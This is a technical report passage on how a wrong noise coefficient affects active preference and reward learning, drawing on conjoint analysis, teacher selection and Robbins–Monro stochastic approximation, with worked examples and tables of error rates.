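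In *Active Learning for Misspecified Models*, Sugiyama (2005) measured both the benefit and the drawback in a regression problem with no human answers. Three learners each fitted a quadratic curve to 100 noisy points. The true curve was either quadratic or had a cubic term of size 0.04 or 0.5 that the model could not represent. The first learner chose its points actively and weighted them. The second chose the points that would be best for a correct model and left them unweighted, and the third sampled its points from the target distribution.

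| Average test error (× 1,000) | No cubic term | Cubic term 0.04 | Cubic term 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, weighted | 1.99 | 2.02 | 5.94 |
| Active, unweighted | 1.34 | 3.27 | 303 |
| Sampled from the target | 2.60 | 2.62 | 6.87 |

When the model was correct, weighting raised the error of active learning by about half, which Sugiyama attributes to the weighted method's higher variance. But a cubic term too small to see on a graph made the unweighted active learner worse than ordinary sampling. With the larger cubic term, its error was 44 times that of ordinary sampling. On eight realistic datasets, the weighted active learner beat ordinary sampling every time, while the unweighted one beat it on only three.

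Bach tested classification, which is closer to learning from comparisons because the answers are categories and the model is logistic or its multiclass version. On synthetic data that the model could not fit exactly, uncertainty sampling, which selects predicted ties when there are two classes, and two other standard methods did worse than random sampling and converged to the wrong parameters. He also found analytically that labels from some parts of the line of maximum uncertainty would be expected to increase the error. The simulations were small, with at most 100 labels and ten repetitions.

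Bach did not recommend full importance weighting either. His method limits how much the weights can vary, then searches for the best compromise between full correction and the current weights. In one of his comparisons, choosing each new point as if its weight would be one worked better than choosing it for full correction.

There is also a practical obstacle. Many preference learners always ask the question with the highest acquisition score, so every other question has zero probability of selection, and no weight can make up for answers that the learner never collects. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, suggest adding randomness, for example by picking uniformly from the pool in a small fraction of cases. They also derive weights for learners that don't repeat questions. If a learner asks M questions from a pool of N, and chose the m-th one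 with probability q, that question's weight is

1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1].

If the learner picks uniformly from the remaining questions, q = 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is one. If it picks uniformly only 5 per cent of the time, a question it would otherwise never ask gets a weight of about 20 when the pool is much larger than the number of questions asked.

A similar limit applies when questions arrive one at a time and the learner decides whether to ask each one. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) analyses a learner that weights each answer by the inverse of the probability of asking the question. The analysis requires this probability to have a minimum above zero across all questions, which caps the weights.

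Farquhar and colleagues found that using weights to correct the bias from active selection helped in linear regression but slightly hurt Bayesian neural networks that classified images of handwritten digits. The networks had about 80,000 parameters and were trained on only a few dozen labels. Such a flexible model overfits, which makes its training error too low. Active selection favours difficult cases, which makes the average error too high. These biases partly cancelled in the neural networks, and weighting removed only the second. Linear regression had little overfitting to offset, so the correction helped.

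They also show that weighting need not increase variance. If the learner favours cases with high loss, those cases get low weights, so the weighted losses can vary less than the unweighted ones. This result applies to the estimate of average loss, though, and estimating that loss more precisely did not produce better neural networks.

A preference learner with a few feature weights is more like the linear regression than the neural network, so there is more reason to correct for selection when training it. The evidence is weaker for large reward models, because results from an image classifier don't show how an indifference threshold or a default answer would affect them.

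### A dispute in marketing research

Market researchers have argued about near-tie questions for two decades. In conjoint analysis, they ask people to compare products with different features, then use the answers to estimate the value of each feature, called a partworth. A widely used program, Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, chooses pairs of products whose estimated values are as close as possible. People rate on a scale how strongly they prefer one product.

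Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, found that this practice inflates the estimates. They simulated 1,000 people with the same partworths, ranging from 10 to 100, for ten features of a laptop bag. Each person answered 20 questions with unbiased random errors. The program's average estimate was 11.8 for the smallest partworth, which is 18 per cent too high, and 111.6 for the largest, which is 12 per cent too high.

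The cause is a version of the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimated the prize tends to win the auction. When the learner picks the pair with the smallest estimated difference, it tends to pick one whose true difference is larger than the estimate.

A smaller example shows how this raises the estimates. Suppose a person values a handle at 20 points and a logo at 10, and each answer has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The learner asks how much more the person values the handle than the logo, then asks for the value of whichever feature appears to be worth less. It then calculates the other feature's value from the two answers.

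In 84 per cent of cases, the logo appears to be worth less than the handle. The learner asks about the logo, then adds the first answer to the logo's value to get the handle's. The first answer's error is above zero on average in these cases, because they exclude the large negative errors that would have made the handle look less valuable. In the remaining 16 per cent, a large negative error makes the handle appear to be worth less, so the learner asks about the handle, and the same error makes the estimate for the logo too high. Averaged over all cases, both estimates are 2.4 points too high, which is 12 per cent for the handle and 24 per cent for the logo.

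The learner in this example has the correct noise model, as did the one in Hauser and Toubia's simulations. The bias they found arises because errors in earlier answers influence which questions are asked later. It disappeared when they redrew the noise to break this connection while keeping the questions nearly balanced. It therefore has a different cause from the bias due to a wrong noise model, though the two can occur together. Under a correct model, it should eventually vanish if the questions keep providing information about every feature, although in their simulations it grew with the number of questions. They suggest asking people simply to choose a product, without a scale, as one way to reduce it.

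Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that a Bayesian analyst can ignore how the questions were chosen. They appeal to the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood function contains everything the data can show about the parameters. The probability of a complete survey is a product of terms of the form

P(question | earlier questions and answers) · P(answer | question, w).

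The rule for choosing questions uses only the earlier questions and answers, so its factor in the likelihood doesn't contain w and cancels in Bayes' rule. The posterior is the same as if the analyst had fixed the same questions in advance.

These conclusions are compatible because they answer different questions. Hauser and Toubia ask what happens on average if researchers repeatedly survey people with the same fixed partworths. Liu, Otter and Allenby ask what an analyst should believe after one particular survey. With a flat prior, the Bayesian estimates in the handle-and-logo example are identical to the original ones, so they are still 2.4 points too high on average over repeated surveys. With a correct prior, overestimates for some people balance underestimates for others across the population.

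The argument that the rule for choosing questions cancels also needs a correct likelihood. If P(answer | question, w) is wrong, the rule still cancels, but the learner's estimate converges to the value of w that fits best under the particular mix of questions it asked. MacKay used the likelihood principle in 1992 to dismiss concern about bias in active learning, but Farquhar and colleagues note that his argument would assume a well-specified model.

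This limitation may matter in real surveys. Hauser and Toubia compared 80 people who answered the program's adaptively chosen, nearly balanced questions with 88 who answered a fixed set. The estimated partworths were 42 per cent larger on average in the adaptive group, a much bigger gap than in the simulation. The groups may have differed by chance, but earlier researchers suggested that people stretch their answers to use the whole response scale. If they do this when the options are nearly equal, a model that assumes a fixed scale will overestimate small differences, an error that the likelihood principle can't correct.

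## How a wrong noise model distorts the choice of the next query

A learner uses its noise model both to choose questions and to interpret the answers, and a wrong model can cause separate errors in each. The choice of questions matters because what a learner with a wrong noise model learns depends on the mix of questions it asks. A wrong β̂ can misrank the candidate questions even before the first answer, when the learner's uncertainty about the person is entirely reasonable.

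### Inflated scores and misranked questions

With a narrow posterior, a question's score is about ½β̂²s²σ(β̂m)(1 − σ(β̂m)), where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of Δ. Doubling β̂ therefore quadruples the score, or expected information, of a predicted tie, even though the answer carries no more information than before.

This inflation would not change the ranking if every candidate were a predicted tie, but it can when the learner compares a predicted tie with a more lopsided question that it is less certain about. Suppose the person's true β is 1 and the learner has the correct m and s for two questions.

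| Question | m | s | Gain with β = 1 (nats) | Score with β̂ = 4 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.0050 |
| B | 1 | 0.075 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 |

Question B is worth almost twice as much as A, but the learner with β̂ = 4 scores A about six times as high as B. It predicts that the person will choose the better option in B 98 per cent of the time, so it calculates that the answer would teach it little. The person actually chooses the better option only 73 per cent of the time. A β̂ that is too low instead makes the learner overrate lopsided questions.

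If the weights can have any length and one β applies to every query, the learner compensates for a wrong β by rescaling the weights. This also corrects its scores for candidate queries once the data outweigh the prior. The queries stay misranked if the length of the weights is fixed, or if different kinds of feedback, people or features need different values of β.

### The robot that asks about speed

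The example from Bıyık and colleagues, in which a robot considers every preferred speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely, shows how large the distortion can be. The calculation here is original and uses a different reward from the earlier one: the person's reward falls with the squared distance between the robot's speed and their preferred speed v. The robot offers a choice between 5 − h and 5 + h, so the utility difference in favour of the faster speed is

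Δ = (v − 5 + h)² − (v − 5 − h)² = 4h(v − 5).

Since v is uniform between 0 and 10, the size of βΔ is uniform between 0 and 20βh. Each answer is equally likely in advance, so the learner's uncertainty about the answer is ln 2 nats. Subtracting the average noise gives

EIG = ln 2 − (1/(20βh)) ∫ H(σ(u)) du, with u running from 0 to 20βh,

where H is the entropy of an answer in nats. The table compares the real gain for a person with β = 0.1 with the scores from a learner that assumes β̂ = 10. It also includes a pair that isn't centred on 5, calculated in the same way but with an uneven predicted split.

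| Speeds shown (m/s) | Real gain, β = 0.1 (bits) | Learner's score, β̂ = 10 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 and 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.45 | 0.99 |

The choice between 4.9 and 5.1 is nearly useless, because even a person whose preferred speed is 10 would choose the faster option only 55 per cent of the time. But under the learner's noise model, a person who prefers 6 would choose the faster option 98 per cent of the time, so the learner scores the question at nearly one bit, the most that any two-option question can provide.

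The learner still ranks 3 against 7 first, so it would choose the best of the three queries if all were available and none carried a penalty. But it estimates that this pair provides only 0.11 bits more than 4.9 against 5.1, when the real difference is about 0.44 bits. If showing the wider pair carries an extra penalty of 0.15 bits, perhaps because the robot needs a larger clear space to move at 7 metres per second, the learner switches to 4.9 against 5.1. A learner with the correct β would accept the penalty and show the wider pair, which provides nearly 200 times as much information.

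A limited set of candidates can have the same effect. If the pair 3 and 7 isn't available, the learner chooses 4.9 against 5.1, which yields 0.002 bits, over 0.5 against 4.5, which yields 0.34 bits. Learners that choose from pre-generated movements often face such limits. In a kitchen task with a robot arm carrying a knife, Merker and colleagues found that few of the available movements stayed clear of both a cat and the stove. Comparisons that would teach the robot to balance the two were therefore rare.

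### Which kind of feedback to request

A learner can also use expected information gain to choose which kind of feedback to request. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with a learner that could request a demonstration, a comparison or a decision about when to stop the robot. To separate errors in choosing requests from errors in interpreting responses, they independently set β̂ to the correct or default value for each step, which gave four versions of the learner.

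In one simulation, the true coefficients were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping, while the default was 1 for all three. The default treated demonstrations as ten times as reliable as they were, and comparisons as a tenth as reliable. Using the correct values to choose what to request mattered a great deal. Once the learner chose comparisons, interpreting them with β̂ = 1 underestimated the person's reliability, which did less harm.

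In another simulation, the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1 and the default was 10. Demonstrations were the most reliable feedback, and the learner mostly requested them even with the default. But it treated them as ten times as reliable as they were, so the correct values mattered more for interpretation than for selection. When the default overestimated every coefficient but comparisons were the most reliable, the correct values were very important for selection, and errors in interpretation also did more damage than in the first simulation.

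The best kind of feedback can depend on β even when the person is equally reliable at every kind. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative at low β and demonstrations at high β. They explain this with a small artificial problem in which a few extreme choices reveal a lot about the reward and many moderate ones reveal little. A noisy person giving a demonstration will often make a moderate choice, whereas a comparison can offer only two extreme ones. However, the comparison may involve a part of the reward that doesn't matter to the person, which becomes more likely as the number of possible rewards grows. A learner that overestimates β may therefore request demonstrations from someone whose comparisons would be more useful.

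In the user study, fitting β to each person significantly improved learning when the learner actively chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). The evidence was weaker for either kind of feedback alone. But the fitted values affected both which feedback the learner requested and how it interpreted the response, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement. The analysis covered 35 trials, five per participant, and if the test treated these as independent, it overstated the certainty of the result.

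These experiments show that a wrong β̂ can lead to choosing the wrong kind of feedback. They don't measure how often it leads to choosing a useless comparison near a tie, which is a different selection problem.

### Which person to ask

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) that when several people share the same reward function but differ in reliability, a less reliable person is often more informative to ask than the most reliable one. If option A is slightly better than B, a perfectly reliable person always chooses A, which shows that A is better but not by how much. If a less reliable person sometimes chooses B, their choices also show that the difference is small.

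One of their selection rules minimises the expected log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the posterior gives to the true reward. Averaged over the learner's own beliefs, this is the same as maximising expected information gain, so the narrow-posterior formula shows which person the rule prefers. For a fixed question, the score is proportional to

β²σ(βm)(1 − σ(βm)).

At a predicted tie, the score always increases with β, so the most reliable person is the best one to ask. Away from a tie, a higher β makes the answer more sensitive to the utility difference but also more predictable. The score then peaks where |βm|·tanh(|βm|/2) = 2, or at β ≈ 2.4/|m|, where m is the expected utility difference. A person with this β chooses the better option about 92 per cent of the time. The ideal β is 2.4 if the expected difference is 1, and 0.6 if it is 4.

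Barnett and colleagues tested teacher selection on a restaurant recommendation problem. Each restaurant had scores for cleanliness and spiciness and a label for whether it was vegan-friendly, and the learner had to find the three weights by querying 21 simulated teachers with β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. In 100 trials of 100 randomly chosen questions each, choosing the teacher by expected log loss or expected squared error worked better than always asking the most reliable teacher, choosing one at random or always using β = 1. The best β fell as learning progressed, because the learner first needed reliable teachers to find the sign of each difference and later needed less reliable ones to find its size.

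The result depends on their learner being given every teacher's β. A perfectly reliable person's choice shows which option is better even if the learner has only a rough estimate of β. But the learner can infer the size of a difference from a mistake rate only if it has an accurate value for how noisy the person is. The error measures also count the length of the weight vector, which doesn't affect how the weights rank the options. Some of the advantage of less reliable teachers may therefore come from learning this length, which is useful only when the reward's scale matters.

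With a wrong β̂, the learner can choose the wrong teacher. Suppose m = 1 and the learner can choose from teachers of every reliability. If it believes they are all twice as reliable as they are, it picks one with a true β of 1.2 instead of 2.4 and gets about 58 per cent of the available information. If it believes they are all half as reliable, it picks one with a true β of 4.8 and gets about 42 per cent. These losses come only from the choice of teacher, before the learner misreads the answer.

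Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose each question together with the person who will answer it. Each person has a separate coefficient for each topic, so a lawyer might be more reliable about legal questions than about music. Their D-optimality score contains the same β² and logistic slope as the formula above. They prove that the most rational person isn't always the most informative.

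They then tested what happens when only selection uses the wrong coefficients. The true values for 20 simulated teachers and five topics were drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. When scoring questions and teachers, the learner added random errors to these values, drawn uniformly between 0 and an upper limit of 1, 2 or 3. The quality of decisions based on the learned reward remained stable in all three cases.

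This is good evidence that selection can tolerate large errors in β̂, but the simulation's design partly explains the result. Utility differences in the simulation are mostly small, so the score usually increases with β and the learner favours the teacher who appears most reliable. Even with errors of up to 3, the teacher with the highest apparent β out of 20 has a true β of about 1.7 on average, compared with 1.9 for the best teacher and 1 for a random one. The learner can therefore badly misjudge each teacher's reliability and still choose a good one. Liu and colleagues tested only overestimates, and they warn that small errors can change the selection when candidates have similar scores.

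In practice, the learner has to estimate the coefficients. In an experiment with real annotators, Liu and colleagues sorted people into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, then estimated the reward and the coefficients together from existing comparisons. To fix the scale, they set every group's coefficient to 1 on one topic. This constraint is stronger than necessary when the groups share a reward, because it also assumes that they are equally reliable on that topic. If they aren't, the error affects the learner's estimates of how reliable each group is on other topics.

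Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, also call it unrealistic to assume that β is known, and show how to estimate it from preference data. They note that three prominent projects on language-model training treated all feedback as coming from one person, even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23 to 37 per cent of the time. This suggests that assuming a single person may be a poor basis for choosing whom to ask, though disagreement doesn't measure β directly.

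### When to stop asking

The learner can also use the score to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's expected information gain and stop when the cost exceeds the gain for every remaining question. The cost can represent how long the question takes to answer, how hard it is to interpret, or how many similar questions the person has already seen.

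An inflated score can make the learner continue when it should stop. If the learner only asks questions that it estimates will gain more than 0.1 bits, and the only remaining speed question is 4.9 against 5.1, a learner with β̂ = 10 estimates a gain of 0.88 bits and asks it. The real gain is 0.002 bits. A β̂ that is too low can make the learner stop while useful questions remain.

Later in questioning, the inflated score and the overconfident posterior can cancel out. In the payment example, suppose the learner has asked n questions near predicted ties and the prior no longer matters. Its estimated variance is then s² = 4/(nβ̂²), and the score of another near-tie is

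β̂²s²/8 = 1/(2n) nats, or about 0.72/n bits.

β̂ cancels because the inflated score exactly offsets the understated variance. A learner that stops when the expected information gain per question falls to 0.01 bits therefore asks about 72 questions for any β̂.

A rule that stops at a chosen level of certainty behaves differently. Barnett and colleagues, for example, stop when the posterior's entropy falls below a threshold. With one unknown price and a roughly Gaussian posterior, this is equivalent to a threshold on the standard deviation. The table compares the rules for a customer whose true β is 0.5 per dollar.

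| β̂ per dollar | Questions until the next one isn't worth 0.01 bits | Questions until the reported standard deviation is 25 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 72 | 256 |
| 1 | 72 | 64 |

Under the certainty rule, doubling β̂ cuts the number of questions to a quarter. Under the cost rule, the number stays the same, but the learner with β̂ = 1 reports a standard deviation of 24 cents when it stops, while one with the correct β would report 47 cents. Someone who relies on the reported uncertainty will trust the estimate too much under either rule.

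Information measured in bits also doesn't show whether a better estimate would improve a decision. Freedman and colleagues address this by directly comparing the penalty for asking a question with the rewards the learner could earn. At each step, their learner either acts on what it knows or asks a teacher. In a recommendation task, this worked better than asking questions for a fixed period and then acting. The learner still needs the right β, because the value of asking depends on how much the answer will reveal.

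### A separate coefficient for each feature

Merker and colleagues' method sets a coefficient for every feature and changes the assumed noise model before each question. The robot first learns from demonstrations and identifies features that the person didn't demonstrate clearly, such as the distance to a human. It then asks the person to focus on those features when comparing two movements, and sets the coefficients of all other features to zero.

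This assumption affects which questions the learner rates as useful. If two movements have the same highlighted features, their score is zero, however much they differ in other ways, so the learner will never choose such a pair to test whether the person is ignoring the other features.

Suppose the person gives a weight of 0.6 to both distance from the human and distance from a laptop. The robot highlights only the human, but the person ignores the instruction and still considers both. If one movement is a unit farther from the human and a unit closer to the laptop than the other, the two are equally good to the person, who chooses each half the time. The learner attributes these answers to the human feature alone and concludes that its weight is zero.

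In general, if x_h and x_l are the differences in the human and laptop features, repeated answers to one question lead to an estimated human weight of

w_h + w_l·(x_l/x_h).

If the movement is a unit farther from the human and half a unit farther from the laptop, the estimate is 0.9 instead of 0.6 (ignoring the limit on the length of the weight vector). The learner may already have learned the laptop weight from the demonstrations, but a coefficient of zero prevents it from using that weight to correct the estimate.

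Selection makes this hard to avoid because the score doesn't depend on x_l. A pair that changes only the human distance scores no higher than one that also changes the laptop distance. If the two differences are unrelated across the selected pairs, the effects of the laptop differences tend to cancel, although the extra variation still makes the answers look noisier. If moving away from the human usually brings the robot closer to the laptop, the error remains.

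Problems can also arise when the attention assumption is correct. Simulated people followed the instructions exactly, but when only one feature needed attention, performance with explanations peaked early and then declined. Merker and colleagues explain that the answers increased the weight on the highlighted feature without showing how to balance it against the others. Because the weight vector had a maximum length, the other weights had to shrink.

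Their study with 12 people was more encouraging. Explanations significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), made the questions easier to answer, and reduced the reported workload. The researchers gave the learner the correct list of features that needed attention, so they didn't test the effect of errors in that list. They also didn't measure how closely people followed the instruction. One participant preferred to balance the features themselves, and another was unsure how much priority to give the highlighted one. Merker and colleagues suggest gradually widening attention to more features as the learner resolves the uncertain ones. Later questions would then reveal how the person balances the features, but the researchers haven't yet tested when to widen attention or whether doing so would confuse people.

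## How the error develops over many queries

Suppose the true β is 0.5 per dollar, but the learner assumes a β̂ of 1. If it only ever offers $10 to a customer whose price is $12, its estimate settles at $11 and stays there. An active learner moves its offer to the new estimate, and the answers there pull the estimate closer to $12. The error therefore shrinks under adaptive offers, at a speed that depends on β̂.

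The calculations for the payment example below are original to this report. They assume that the price is the only unknown, each offer equals the current estimate, the noise is symmetric around the true price, and offers are close enough to the tie for the choice curve to be nearly straight.

### The update when each offer is the current estimate

Let eₙ be the distance of the n-th offer from the true price, and let r = β/β̂. If every offer is at distance d, the estimate settles at distance d(1 − r). Near the tie, the same rule holds for a mix of offers, with d replaced by their average distance. The next offer equals the new estimate, so on average

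eₙ₊₁ = (1 − r) · (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n.

Combining this with the same equation for the previous offer gives

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − r/n) · eₙ.

The rule also follows from the size of each step. After n answers near the tie, the learner's variance is about 4/(nβ̂²), so an acceptance lowers the estimate by about 2/(nβ̂) and a refusal raises it by the same amount. If the offer is too high by e, the customer accepts with probability ½ + βe/4. Steps down are therefore slightly more likely than steps up, and the estimate moves towards the true price by re/n on average.

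Multiplying the factors from the first query to the n-th shows how much of the initial error is left. For r below 1, the product is approximately

n^(−r)/Γ(1 − r),

where Γ is the gamma function. For a given r, the denominator is a constant.

With the correct β̂, r is 1 and the expected error disappears at once, leaving only random noise. With β̂ = 4β, the expected error shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many queries. If the first offer is off by 1/β, the expected error is still 0.45/β after ten queries, the number Merker and colleagues asked per task, and 0.26/β after 100.

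The learner reports a standard deviation of 2/(β̂√n), which is 0.05/β after 100 queries. The expected error is then about five times as large. After 10,000 queries both are smaller, but the expected error is 16 times the reported standard deviation.

### Random error and reported uncertainty

The expected error is an average over all the answers the customer might have given, and individual estimates vary around it. The table gives the expected error and the size of this variation for a customer with β = 0.5 per dollar, after 100 offers that started $2 from the true price.

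| β̂ per dollar | Expected error | Actual standard deviation | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $0.00 | $0.46 | $0.80 |
| 0.5 (correct) | $0.00 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| 1 | $0.11 | $0.47 | $0.20 |
| 2 | $0.52 | $0.52 | $0.10 |

For r above ½, the variance after many queries is

(4/(β²n)) · r²/(2r − 1).

The part before the dot is the variance with the correct β̂. Halving β̂ makes r = 2 and raises the actual variance by only a third, but the variance the learner reports is three times the actual one. Raising β̂ to 1.5 times β also increases the actual variance by a third. At β̂ = 2β the denominator reaches zero, and the actual variance falls as (log n)/n instead of the usual 1/n. For larger β̂ it falls as n^(−2r). The posterior variance still falls as 1/n in both cases.

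This reverses the earlier result for repeated offers at one price, where halving β̂ did twice as much damage as doubling it. An estimate that overshoots does much less harm if the next offer can correct it.

An early error can also last a long time. On average, an error present at query m shrinks to about (m/n)^r of its size by query n. If the first ten answers mislead the learner and β̂ = 4β, it needs about 150 more queries to halve the resulting error. An informative prior has a similar effect, because the learner starts with smaller steps. A wrong prior that counts for as much as ten answers leaves 55 per cent of the initial error after 100 queries, instead of 26 per cent.

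These numbers are less reliable when β̂ is high, because early offers can lie on the flat parts of the learner's assumed curve. The straight-line calculation gives these offers too much weight, so the estimate should move somewhat faster, and the reported standard deviation should be somewhat larger, than calculated. The calculation becomes accurate once the offers are close to the true price.

### Step sizes in stochastic approximation

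Statisticians studied almost the same procedure long before preference learning. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, wanted to find the level x at which an experiment's average response equals a target α, without knowing the response curve. The experiment could be a test of how large a dose makes half of a group of animals respond. Their method is

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − aₙ(yₙ − α),

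where yₙ is the response at xₙ and aₙ is a step size chosen in advance. The method converges to the right level if the steps add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. The steps can then cover any distance, while the random errors they add stay limited.

In the payment example, the target is an acceptance rate of one half and the step is aₙ = 4/(nβ̂). Any positive, finite β̂ satisfies both conditions, so the estimate eventually reaches the true price even if the noise level the learner assumes is badly wrong.

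Chung (1954), in *On a Stochastic Approximation Method*, derived how fast such estimates converge. For steps of c/n, the variance in his theorem is σ²c²/[n(2α₁c − 1)], where α₁ is the slope of the response curve at the target and σ² is the variance of a response there. This variance is smallest when c = 1/α₁. The slope in the payment example is β/4, so the best step is 4/(nβ), which a learner takes if β̂ is correct. The product α₁c is r, and Chung's condition that it exceed ½ becomes β̂ < 2β.

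Chung's theorem also required the response curve to keep rising in proportion to distance, which ruled out yes-or-no answers, since a probability can't exceed one. Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *Two Approximations to the Robbins-Monro Process*, removed this requirement. They also replaced the response curve with a straight line so they could calculate the exact error for any step size and number of queries. The table, based on their figures, gives the results after 30 queries.

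| r | Share of the initial error left | Variance from noise, relative to r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 43% | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 17% | 1.08 |
| 0.6 | 6% | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 1% | 1.01 |
| 1.2 | 0% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0% | 1.36 |

At r = 0.6, the variance from noise is eventually 80 per cent above the best possible value, but after 30 queries it is only 7 per cent above. At r = 0.2, the variance from noise is even lower than with the best step, because a learner that barely moves picks up little noise, and most of its error comes from its first guess. In a short questionnaire, the damage from a high β̂ therefore depends heavily on how good that guess was.

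Hodges and Lehmann preferred to risk making the step too large rather than too small. Large steps correspond to a low β̂, so this agrees with Ghosal and colleagues' advice to err on the low side, though for a different reason. Hodges and Lehmann said they didn't know how straight a real response curve must be for their calculation to hold. Their only evidence was a sampling experiment, whose results agreed reasonably well with the straight-line theory even though its curve looked far from straight.

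Joseph's method in *Efficient Robbins-Monro Procedure for Binary Data* is closer to a Bayesian preference learner. He starts with a prior for the unknown level and derives the best steps for yes-or-no data under an assumed curve. He proves that the estimate converges whatever slope the experimenter assumes, but warns that a poor guess can slow convergence. In simulations with six differently shaped curves and 20 responses each, his method and the standard one performed about equally well when the target was a 50 per cent response. The standard method was given the true slope, so the simulations test the effect of a wrong shape more than the effect of a wrong β̂.

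### Estimating the slope as well

An experimenter can estimate the slope from the responses instead of guessing it. Wu (1983), in *Efficient Model-Based Sequential Designs for Sensitivity Experiments*, fits the position and slope of a logistic curve after each response, then runs the next test where the fitted curve reaches the target. With a straight-line approximation, this becomes the Robbins–Monro method with an estimated slope, so it should eventually be as accurate as if the slope were known.

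Wu compared the methods in up to 500 simulated experiments per setting. Each experiment began with ten responses spread over five levels and continued until there were 35 responses. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error at that point in one setting, where the true curve was logistic with β = 1 and the target was a 50 per cent response.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Fitted logistic curve | 0.36 |
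| Robbins–Monro, estimated slope (best version) | 0.45 |
| Robbins–Monro, step four times the theoretical best | 0.73 |
| Robbins–Monro, theoretically best step | 1.19 |

A learner with β̂ = β/4 would take the step that is four times too large, yet this step did much better than the correct one. This is probably because some experiments started far from the target, where the response is almost certain. There, each response moves the estimate by only about half of c/n, however far it still has to go, so small steps take a long time to cover the distance. The straight-line calculation doesn't show this delay because in it the pull grows in proportion to the error.

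Wu's result supports estimating the slope when possible. But the ten starting responses came from a range of levels, which gave the method information about the slope that a learner asking only about near ties might not have. Wu also discarded experiments in which those responses didn't produce a finite estimate.

Another approach is to use steps that shrink more slowly than 1/n, then average all the estimates. David Ruppert and Boris Polyak proposed this in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and it reaches the best possible rate without a good guess of the slope. A Bayesian learner with a fixed β̂ doesn't do this, because its posterior makes the steps shrink as 1/n.

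### Offers spread over a wide range

The usual rate is lost because the learner asks near its current estimate. Suppose instead that the learner spreads n offers over a range of width W, wide enough that the customer almost always refuses at the bottom and accepts at the top. With the correct β̂, the variance of the estimate is W/(βn), compared with 4/(β²n) for adaptive offers. If the range is $20 and β = 0.5 per dollar, spreading the offers gives 2.5 times the variance of adaptive offers.

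The advantage of spreading the offers is that β̂ matters much less, and hardly at all if the offers are evenly spaced. The learner looks for the price at which the predicted number of acceptances equals the actual number. Making the assumed curve steeper raises the predicted acceptance rate above that price and lowers it below that price by the same total amount, so the predicted number stays the same. If the learner spreads its offers from $2 to $22 and the customer accepts half of them, the estimate is $12 for any β̂ whose curve fits within that range. Wu discusses a similar method, the Spearman–Kärber estimator, which also depends on a wide enough range of levels.

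If the learner picks its offers at random from the range, more of them may fall on one side of the true price by chance, and the errors in the predicted probabilities no longer cancel exactly. Write p for the real acceptance probability at distance d from the true price, and p̂ for the probability that the learner would predict there if it knew the price. The variance is

(W/n) · ∫ [p(1 − p) + (p − p̂)²] dd.

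The p(1 − p) term contributes 1/β. The other term is zero if β̂ is correct, and approaches (2 ln 2 − 1)/β as β̂ grows without limit. Overestimating β therefore raises the variance by at most a factor of 2 ln 2, about 1.39. This limit doesn't apply to underestimates, for which the factor keeps growing as β̂ falls. The table compares each design after many queries with the same design under the correct β̂.

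| β̂ | Variance factor, adaptive offers | Variance factor, random offers |
|---|---|---|
| β/4 | 2.29 | 1.74 |
| β/2 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| β | 1 | 1 |
| 2β | Grows as log n | 1.07 |
| 4β | Grows as √n | 1.19 |
| Very large | Grows almost as n | 1.39 |

Adaptive offers are still better if β̂ is about right. The next table gives the typical error in dollars, including expected error and noise, for β = 0.5 per dollar. The adaptive learner starts $2 from the true price, and the other learner picks its offers at random from a $20 range.

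| Offers | β̂ | Error after 100 | Error after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.5 (correct) | $0.40 | $0.13 |
| Random | 0.5 (correct) | $0.63 | $0.20 |
| Adaptive | 2 | $0.73 | $0.42 |
| Random | 2 | $0.69 | $0.22 |

When β̂ is four times too high, the adaptive and random learners are about equally accurate after 100 offers, but after 1,000 the adaptive learner's error is almost twice the random learner's. The random learner underestimates its error by a factor of about 2.2 regardless of the number of offers. For the adaptive learner, that factor rises from about 7 after 100 offers to 13 after 1,000.

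### Probabilistic bisection

Some search methods make a stronger assumption about noise, that every answer has the same probability of pointing in the right direction, however close the question is to the true tie. In probabilistic bisection, which Horstein introduced in 1963, the learner keeps a probability distribution over the unknown value and always asks about the distribution's median. Suppose the learner assumes that answers are right with probability p. When the customer accepts an offer, the learner multiplies the probability of every lower price by 2p and that of every higher price by 2(1 − p). When the customer refuses, it swaps the two factors.

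This works extremely well if p is constant and known. Waeber, Frazier and Henderson report in *Probabilistic Bisection Search for Stochastic Root Finding* that the expected error then falls exponentially with the number of queries. In the payment example, though, the chance of a correct answer falls to one half as the offer approaches the true price. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016) point out in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* that the same happens whenever a continuous signal passes through zero under steady noise.

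A learner that still assumes a constant p becomes overconfident much faster than one with a wrong β̂. With p = 0.7, its expected gain is 0.12 bits for every query, whereas the logistic learner's expected gain near the tie falls as 0.72/n bits after n queries. Over 100 queries, the constant-p learner's expected gain adds up to about 12 bits, enough to narrow a $20 range to half a cent. A learner with the correct logistic model would still have a standard deviation of 40 cents.

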